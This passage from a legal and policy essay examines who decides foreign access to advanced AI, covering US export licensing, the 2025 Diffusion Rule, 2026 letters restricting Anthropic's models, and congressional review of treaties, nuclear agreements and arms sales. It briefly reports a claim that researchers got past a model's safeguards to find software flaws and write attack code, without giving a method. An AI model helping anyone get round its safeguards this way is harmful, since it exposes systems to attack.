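The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on applications to supply firms that are on certain US restricted lists and located in countries under a US arms embargo. The report lists the applicant, buyer, item and decision for each application, but everything except the overall statistics is confidential. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that committees could already request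 all this information and now receive it without asking.

Japan and Germany are under no such embargo, so a licence to send AGI weights to either would not appear in the annual report. An independent board that had to publish its reasons and defend them in court would face more outside scrutiny than BIS does, although no elected official could tell it what to decide.

### Is-informed letters

BIS can also require a licence for an item that previously needed none, even one that isn't on the control list, by sending an is-informed letter to a named company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as a confidential written notice, and the requirement takes effect at once. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2023) that one company might receive a letter while its competitor did not, which puts the first at a disadvantage.

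The power to send these letters comes from clauses in the export regulations. One clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) let BIS notify exporters that they needed a licence for certain microprocessors if it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion to prohibited uses or users. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, two ranks below the head of BIS, could give or order the notice. The notice could be oral if a signed version followed within two working days.

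The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added a section on foreign military intelligence that contains a similar clause. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Commerce relied on that clause for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, along with a power Congress had given it to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The Secretary of Commerce signed the letter himself.

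*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letters as a way to avoid the delay of public rulemaking. Section 4821 already exempts most export rules from public comment, although the 2018 statute requires a comment period when the government identifies an emerging technology. A letter also avoids publication. Because it does not change the regulations, the duty to notify Congress of changes does not appear to apply.

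The other departments may not get a say either. In July 2026, Kessler told a House committee that a letter, unlike a licence, needs no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were increasingly replacing rules that apply to everyone. The secrecy can be temporary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that letters often come before public restrictions. In 2022, for example, BIS sent letters to chip companies before its October rule on exports to China.

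The President can dismiss everyone who works on such a letter, so it meets Roberts's test, but voters may never learn that BIS sent it. Still, a letter can stop a dangerous transfer the same day, and a board that ruled on AGI would probably need an equivalent power.

### When the state owns the system

If the US government built AGI itself and classified the model weights, an official who wanted to share them would instead need to determine whether the government may disclose classified information to another state. The National Disclosure Policy, based on a 1971 memorandum from the Nixon administration, governs such disclosures of classified military information.

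The policy sets the highest level of secrecy at which officials may share each category of information with each country. Within those limits, officials must still make sure that each disclosure serves American foreign policy and military aims and brings the United States a benefit at least equal to the value of the information. They must also make sure that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States would, and they may disclose no more than the purpose requires.

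Disclosures beyond the limits need an exception. An interagency committee that includes State, Defense and the armed services normally decides whether to grant one, though the Secretary of Defense or his deputy can also do so. No elected person has to approve, but every committee member represents an official whom the President can dismiss. The conditions for disclosure include adequate safeguards by the recipient and a benefit to the United States, and security specialists can judge only the safeguards.

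The President's legal position is also stronger than it is over commercial exports. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance.

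Justice Blackmun wrote that the President's authority over national security information comes mainly from his position as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". The case is a closer precedent for an AGI board than most of the decisions people cite on presidential power, because it concerned an independent body reviewing an executive decision about access to secrets.

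However, *Egan* does not rule out a role for Congress. The Court found that the employment statute did not give the Board this power, and Blackmun qualified the tradition of judicial deference with "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Long before *Egan*, in 1946, Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries so tightly that even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost access.

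A statute that gave an independent board the final decision over classified AGI would invite a constitutional challenge. A statute on company exports would largely avoid that challenge, because commercial export control rests on Congress's power over foreign commerce. The case against an independent body is therefore stronger when the state owns the system, at least in American law.

### Britain, the European Union and China

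In Britain, the Secretary of State for Business and Trade currently holds the power to grant export licences under the Export Control Act 2002. Officials from the trade, foreign and defence ministries in the Export Control Joint Unit decide most applications in the minister's name and refer the most sensitive ones to ministers. They apply eight published criteria, covering matters such as human rights, regional stability and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on.

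Parliament sees licensing decisions afterwards, in an annual report that the Act requires and in more frequent statistics. A House of Commons committee can question ministers about them, but members do not vote on individual licences. Judges can review a licence, but in Al-Haq's case about fighter-jet parts they left the minister a lot of discretion.

The European Union divides these decisions between EU institutions and member states. The European Commission can update the common list of dual-use items in Regulation 2021/821 by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' ministers object. An authority in the exporter's country decides on each licence. This may be a ministry or, as in Sweden, a separate agency. Before approving an export that another member state has recently refused in an essentially identical case, the authority must consult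 that state, but it may approve the export even if that state objects. The authority can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as BIS does by letter.

The EU adopted this regulation under its powers over trade, not foreign policy. The European Court of Justice had approved that approach in *Werner* (1995), after Germany refused a company permission to export a furnace to Libya. The court held that a restriction on exports is still trade policy even if its purpose is foreign policy or security. This weakens premise 1 as a claim about legal categories, because European law puts the same decision under trade. It weakens the political claim less, because the court also accepted that a member state may block an export for its own security.

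China's Export Control Law of 2020 leaves the decision to political authorities who do not answer to voters in competitive elections. The Ministry of Commerce handles most dual-use licences. It reports to the State Council, China's cabinet, and on military matters to the Central Military Commission. With their superiors' approval, the authorities can impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. A company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the outcome is final and the company cannot challenge it in court. This arrangement meets Locke's demand for a single command over foreign affairs at least as well as a democracy's does.

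The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states formed in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Britain, the United States, most EU countries and Russia belong to it, but China does not. Members agree on common lists of controlled items by consensus, so one state can block an addition. They exchange information about some refusals, but each government decides for itself whether to approve an export to a particular recipient.

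The table below compares how these systems divide the work.

| System | Who sets the list | Who grants permission | Who can overrule | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company exports | Commerce, with other departments | BIS | The interagency committees, then the President | The bureau on appeal; courts on narrow grounds; Congress through reports |
| US classified military information | Officials who classify information under presidential rules | The department that holds it, within the disclosure policy; a committee for exceptions | The Secretary of Defense and the President | Mainly congressional committees |
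| Britain | Ministers, by orders laid before Parliament | The Secretary of State, usually through officials | Ministers | A parliamentary committee afterwards; courts |
| European Union | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | National authorities | National governments, as far as their own law allows | National courts; annual reporting at EU level |
| China | The Ministry of Commerce and other authorities, with approval from above | Mainly the Ministry of Commerce | The State Council and, on military matters, the Central Military Commission | Administrative review, whose outcome is final |
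| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member states, by consensus | Each member state | No international body | Other members, through exchanged information |

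## How the US executive has controlled foreign access to AI since 2025

Since 2025, two administrations have made most of the big decisions on foreign access to AI outside the export licensing process and without a vote in Congress. They issued general rules, made deals with other governments, wrote to a single company and, in one case, apparently only made a request. Under the licensing process, an application reaches the President only when members of his cabinet disagree about it.

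### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors. Countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures could still get the best American models and the chips to train them.

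The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Each remaining country had a quota of about 50,000 top-end chips over three years, which its government could double by signing a security agreement with the United States.

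A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and the 18 partner countries. A linked provision covered weights trained abroad on American chips. BIS left out published weights. It also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, because blocking those would have achieved little.

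Ranking states by how far the United States trusts them is foreign policy even in the narrow sense. An elected President's administration drew up the ranking, published its reasons at length and gave the public four months to comment, but voters had already chosen his successor. On 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period closed and most of the obligations were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it.

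The formal repeal took another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 among the parts that BIS deleted in November 2026. Until then, the licence requirement for model weights remained in American regulations, although the government had promised not to enforce it. The regulations now contain no requirement specific to weights, but BIS can still impose one on a single company by letter.

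Allies disliked the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company in Warsaw or Lisbon faced limits that a company in Berlin did not. Two European commissioners publicly objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The repeal met their objection, but it also showed them that American commitments on AI might be short-lived.

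### Bargains with the Emirates and China

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate country by country. In May 2025, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Biden's rule had put the UAE in the middle tier, with a quota. Its leaders got a better offer by dealing with Trump in person, and promised to invest in American data centres in return. The Commerce Department did not announce its approval of large sales to G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, until November. A board that granted access by fixed criteria could not have made this bargain, so the case supports the strong version of the one-voice argument.

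Trump also personally decided to allow sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025 he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, that he had told President Xi Jinping, and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. The H200 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China.

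The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that sales to China will not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

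The testing requirement also helps to explain how the government could collect its 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Trump instead imposed a 25 per cent import duty on certain advanced chips. The H200s are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China.

The H200 sales are the clearest case in this period of an elected official deciding which foreign state may have a technology. Trump announced the decision in his own name, so voters who disliked it knew whom to blame. It was harder for them to tell what the policy was. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Commerce in November 2026, he also said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should get nothing above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department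 for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). That seems to conflict with a rule, ten months old by then, that allowed the H200. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, or Trump may have changed his mind.

Some members of Congress proposed a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would let Congress block such sales.

### Anthropic's own list

Until June 2026, developers alone decided which foreigners could use their frontier models, except where sanctions or embargoes applied. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let partners find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic limited access because of what the model could do, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for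 Congress's research service.

Anthropic, a private company in San Francisco, therefore decided whether a European bank or power company could use Mythos to look for holes in its defences. It widened access on 2 June, partly to placate European organisations, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic is neither an elected government nor an independent public body, and no legislature had given it a mandate to choose among countries. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has at least as much reason to object to this arrangement as to an expert board.

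On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. A week later, Anthropic released two models built on the same technology. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, and released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against misuse.

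### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before it could give access to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for Americans.

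An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to press reports summarised in a Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq. Users who did so might be able to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic examined the technique and disagreed about its importance, but outsiders could not check who was right. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Anthropic's view that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models.

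Lutnick relied on the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, in section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute, and on the clause about foreign military intelligence, in section 744.22(b) of the regulations. Mayer Brown's lawyers found problems with the way he used both:

- "Technology" in the regulations means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify the item. Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
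- The military intelligence clause concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian engineer in Toronto.
- BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on its website.

The House of Representatives had passed the bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale, which suggests that BIS officials doubted they already had the power it would give them. This is not proof, because a bill can also remove doubt about an existing power. Still, Lutnick was acting on authority that only the House had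 voted to give him.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that it could now supply Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another AI developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were. Both companies were now settling privately with the government who would receive their models.

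Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored both models. (Thubron reports that Fable 5 had already returned for users who passed nationality checks, which conflicts with Harris and Cho's account.)

### Speed, secrecy and the courts

There is a serious case for acting this way. If the reported weakness had been as bad as officials feared, delay would have given foreign intelligence services more time to use it. A public rule would have taken longer and might have told attackers what to look for. Cutting off remote access also does less lasting harm than most emergency measures, because the government can restore it. Mayer Brown's lawyers have doubts about the legal basis but accept that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual support.

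A ban on foreigners may not have suited the danger, because a method of getting past the safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Export law, which deals with foreigners, was probably the quickest compulsory tool officials had, since the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary scheme.

The need to keep attack methods secret also doesn't justify hiding how officials choose trusted partners. RUSI asks who sets these tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. It contrasts the American scheme with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models.

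One customer sued the government less than two weeks after the shutdown. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian developers in Canada. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory authority, one of the few questions about export controls that courts will consider. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Anthropic did not join the suit. A spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

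Legion dropped its suit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could make the same claim again. Courts may rarely get to decide the question, because such an order can achieve its purpose in a few weeks.

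Courts did rule on another dispute between Anthropic and the government. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August a federal judge struck down one of the two designations for violating the company's constitutional rights and the Administrative Procedure Act. In September an appeals court upheld the other. The export-control system is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have made the same procedural argument against Lutnick's letter.

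The earlier quarrel also makes the letter harder to interpret. RUSI sees it as part of an effort to make a public example of Anthropic. Harris and Cho's chronology is consistent with that reading, but also with a sincere response to a security report. If Commerce had published its criteria, outsiders could have compared how it treated Anthropic with how it treated other companies.

### Reactions abroad

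Allied governments learned in June that their citizens could lose a frontier model overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines of that month's G7 summit in Evian. European leaders also met Trump together with AI companies, but according to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. RUSI describes the meeting as an attempt by European leaders to join a conversation that the White House and Anthropic were having without them.

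RUSI expects such orders to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to rely on its own systems. At about the same time, the European Commission announced a package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. The order gave supporters of these projects a good example, though it can't have caused the projects, which must have taken months to prepare. The UAE already has its own family of models, Falcon. Other governments can turn to Chinese models with published weights, which American officials can't switch off.

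These reactions support the point that an ally gains little from access that an official can withdraw at will. They are not evidence that allies would trust an independent American board more. The allies objected to depending on the United States, and they would still depend on it if a board in Washington made the decisions.

### Britain's safety testers

In September 2026 the administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed this decision and that developers could again share models early for safety testing. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the report, so the evidence for its account is thin.

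If this account is accurate, the executive decided whether a close ally's government body could examine the most capable American models, then reversed that decision within weeks. No public order named the official responsible or cited a legal power, though a mere request would not need one. Companies could in principle have refused, but what had happened to Anthropic in June gave them good reason not to.

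This decision came closer to sharing AI with another state than any other decision about model access in this period. Voters also had the least information with which to judge it.

### The November 2026 rule

By contrast, the remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 15 November 2026 was a long public document. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explained the reasons for the rule, including the risk that rented computing power could help foreign actors build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

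The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is the government's measure of a chip's power, and 12 million units is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

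The rule also created a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce, an appointed official, can add other countries without a vote in Congress or a decision by the President, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

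WilmerHale doubts that the statute lets BIS regulate all of this, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the June letter. BIS also maintained that an older control had always applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. It advised companies that had violated this control to report themselves, though many had probably relied on its earlier advice that computing services fell outside its rules.

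The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their regulations. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for delaying controls. The press release gave voters more information than usual about who had made the decision, but apparently only because the officials were in conflict.

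### How far elected officials decided

The table compares the main decisions that affected more than one sale.

| Decision | Who announced it | Published reasons | What those affected could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS under President Biden | Long | Comment before most duties began |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 and January 2026 | President Trump, then BIS | Yes, in the rule | Nothing before the rule took effect |
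| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | Two legal powers and a general security concern | Sue on narrow grounds |
| Request about British testers, September 2026 | Nobody | None | Refuse, at some risk |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | BIS, naming the Treasury and the National Security Council as authors | Long | Comment after the rule took effect |

Trump made the H200 decision himself. Appointed officials whom a President could dismiss made the other decisions, and the public record does not show how much Trump knew about each. This satisfies premise 2 if Chief Justice Roberts's chain of accountability is enough.

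The last link in that chain, from the President to the voters, was weak throughout this period. Biden issued the Diffusion Rule after voters had elected his successor, and the Constitution bars Trump, now in his second term, from a third. They therefore could not have voted either President out over any decision in the table. Voters could still punish a President's party, which he may care about, but that threat is weaker than the one the argument relies on. A board whose members serve fixed terms would not face even that threat, so the comparison still favours elected officials, though by less than premise 2 suggests.

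Congress held the executive somewhat accountable after the fact. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee invited Lutnick to a public hearing on 10 December to explain his department's handling of Nvidia's exports. When he withdrew, the chairman, Tim Scott, a Republican like the President, threatened to compel him to testify. The White House denied a report that it had told Lutnick not to appear, according to the Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*.

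Lutnick then agreed to a sworn, closed-door interview on 17 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*. House Democrats were also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, had influenced his decisions on chips, but they had established no wrongdoing. Unlike voters, the senators could question Lutnick under oath, but any chips that had reached China by then were already in use.

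## What legislatures decide: treaties, nuclear agreements and arms sales

American law gives Congress a say in some transfers before they happen, as well as the chance to question a commerce secretary about exports afterward. Premise 2 allows either Congress or the President to decide. Congress has legislated on sharing nuclear technology since 1946 and has reviewed large arms sales since the 1970s. It has been much better at setting general terms than at stopping particular transfers.

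### Ways to make a promise to an ally

The United States makes binding agreements with other countries by three main routes.

| Route | Who must agree | Can it override an earlier statute? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes, if it is written to take effect without further legislation | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
| Agreement approved by statute | The President and a majority of each house | Yes, through the statute | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, 2020 |
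| Executive agreement | The President alone | No | Quebec Agreement, 1943 |

Treaties account for only a small share of US international agreements made since the Second World War. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding agreement after it is made, including those a President makes alone. Secret agreements go only to certain leaders and committees.

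If the United States wanted to promise Britain access to each new AGI system for the next twenty years, a President could make that promise alone, but only within existing law. He could tell officials to approve the export licences, because the export-control statute allows them to, but he could not override a statute that forbade the transfer. His successor could cancel the instruction on the first day in office.

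An agreement approved by statute suits such a promise best. It needs only a simple majority in each house, whereas a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all senators vote. It also gives a role to the House of Representatives, whose members face election every two years. The same statute can change the export rules and pay for guarding the system abroad.

A treaty might still need a statute to carry it out. In 2007 the American and British governments signed a treaty that let approved companies and public bodies in the two countries transfer much military equipment to each other without individual licences. The Senate consented in 2010, and Congress passed a separate law to implement the treaty. It came into force in 2012, five years after it was signed, and AI developers release several generations of frontier models in that time.

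An ally could not count on either form to last. In American courts, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, even if this breaches international law. Presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power. In December 2023 Congress barred any President from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar clause to an AGI agreement, though a President might dispute whether the clause was binding.

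### Nuclear sharing with Britain

After the Second World War, Britain learned that it could not rely on a promise made by a President alone. British research had helped persuade the American government that an atomic bomb was feasible, but by the end of 1942 the American project was far ahead. Its managers limited the information they shared to what Britain could use during the war. Winston Churchill protested to President Roosevelt, and they signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943.

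Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. The agreement restored the exchange of information and set up a joint committee in Washington to oversee it. In return, Churchill left it to the President to decide what commercial benefit Britain would get from atomic energy after the war. In September 1944 they added a short memorandum saying that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

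Roosevelt did not tell Congress about either document. After he died in April 1945, his officials could not find the misfiled American copy of the 1944 memorandum, so the British supplied one.

Congress then wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. The act barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also tightly restricted information about weapons, and anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. President Truman, who did know about the Quebec Agreement, signed the act on 1 August 1946, ending the promise less than three years after Roosevelt made it.

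Churchill later told the House of Commons that Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, had said there would have been no act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. But when officials told congressional leaders about the agreement in 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled that Britain could veto American use of the bomb, and demanded that the veto be removed. In January 1948 Britain gave it up, along with much of its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for a limited exchange of information. If Roosevelt had consulted Congress in 1943, it might have approved a narrower promise, or none, but Britain would at least have known what it could rely on.

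In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, without consulting Parliament. They did so because Britain had lost American help, they feared the Soviet Union, and they wanted to keep Britain's standing as a great power. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

Congress reopened the exchange in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed cooperation on civil nuclear power and let the government tell allies some facts about its weapons, such as their size and effects, for use in military planning. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower asked for more freedom to work with Britain. An amendment of 2 July 1958 let him share weapon designs and nuclear materials with any ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain met.

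Britain and the United States signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It lay before Congress for 30 days, Congress did not object, and it came into force on 4 August. The two governments have amended it several times since, and in 2024 they removed the expiry date from the part that covers transfers of materials and equipment.

A promise backed by a statute has therefore outlasted a dozen Presidents, which supports involving the legislature. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the statute, because by 1958 Britain had also become a more useful partner, with its own hydrogen bomb and research worth trading. The 1958 condition would be a bad one to copy for AGI, since it rewarded the ally for building the weapon itself. If allies had to make "substantial progress" of their own to qualify, they would have a reason to start more AGI projects.

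### Civil nuclear agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs cooperation on civil nuclear power. A country must have an agreement under this section before American companies can sell it reactors, reactor fuel or major components. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The State Department negotiates the agreement with the help and agreement of the Energy Department, and consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
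2. The State Department writes an assessment of the risk that the cooperation will help the country to get nuclear weapons.
3. The President decides in writing that the agreement will promote American security and not put it at unreasonable risk.
4. He sends the text to the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days of consultation.
5. Congress then has a further 60 days to consider it.

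The 30-day and 60-day periods count only days of "continuous session", which exclude longer recesses, so the wait can be much longer than three calendar months.

The next step depends on whether the agreement meets nine conditions in the section. One is that a country without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. Another gives the United States a say over whether the country may enrich or reprocess the material it receives. An agreement that meets every condition takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto. If the President has exempted the agreement from a condition, it takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. Congress often does nothing, in which case an agreement that meets every condition takes effect and an exempted one does not.

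India needed such an exemption because it had tested nuclear weapons and did not allow inspection of its military sites. Congress changed the law in 2006 and approved the agreement by statute in 2008. President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Russia in May 2008, and the waiting period gave him time to withdraw it in September, after Russia invaded Georgia. President Obama submitted it again in 2010, and it took effect in January 2011.

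No resolution of disapproval has ever stopped a section 123 agreement, but Congress has sometimes added terms. In 1985 it approved an agreement with China but barred exports until the President certified several things about China's conduct, which no President did until 1998.

Section 123 is a promising model for sharing AGI because legislators review the general terms for a country and leave individual shipments to others. Its standing conditions also appear to work in foreign policy, which Locke doubted was possible, partly because the exemption lets a President depart from them if he can persuade Congress. Its weakness is the wait of three months or more, which is tolerable for a reactor that takes years to build but could leave a frontier AI system out of date.

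### Arms sales and the loss of the legislative veto

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gives Congress less time to review individual arms deals. The executive must notify Congress of sales above certain values, whether the government makes the sale or licenses a company to make it. Congress then has 30 calendar days to review the sale, or 15 if the buyer is NATO, a NATO member, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea. By custom, the State Department informally shows major sales to senior members of the two foreign affairs committees before it formally notifies Congress.

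Section 36 originally let Congress stop a government sale by majority votes in both houses, and the President could not veto their decision. Congress came closest to doing so in 1981, when President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia five AWACS radar aircraft and other equipment for 8.5 billion dollars. The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale. Reagan lobbied senators one by one and promised in writing to certify, before delivery, that Saudi Arabia had met conditions on security and the use of the aircraft. The Senate then voted 52 to 48 to let the sale go ahead.

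Two years later, the Supreme Court ended this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. A statute let either house of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House did so by a resolution that neither the Senate nor the President had to approve. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

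Justice White dissented and listed dozens of statutes that the ruling put in doubt, including those on arms sales and nuclear exports. He warned that Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand its power to the executive and independent agencies. Locke had made a similar point about standing laws.

Congress replaced the legislative veto in section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act with a joint resolution of disapproval. Majorities in both houses can no longer block a sale if the President vetoes the resolution. Overriding the President's veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, so a President with the support of 34 senators can complete any sale.

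In May 1986, within months of the change, both houses voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. Reagan took shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate's vote to override him, 66 to 34, fell one short of the two-thirds required.

The law also lets the President skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, citing the threat from Iran, used this power for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about eight billion dollars. Congress passed three resolutions to block some of the sales, and President Trump vetoed all three in July. The Senate tried to override him, but less than a majority of its members voted to do so. The State Department's inspector general later found that Pompeo had followed the statute,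 which does not define an emergency, but that the department had not fully assessed the danger to civilians in Yemen. Secretaries of State from both parties have used the power since, including for sales to Israel in 2023 and 2025.

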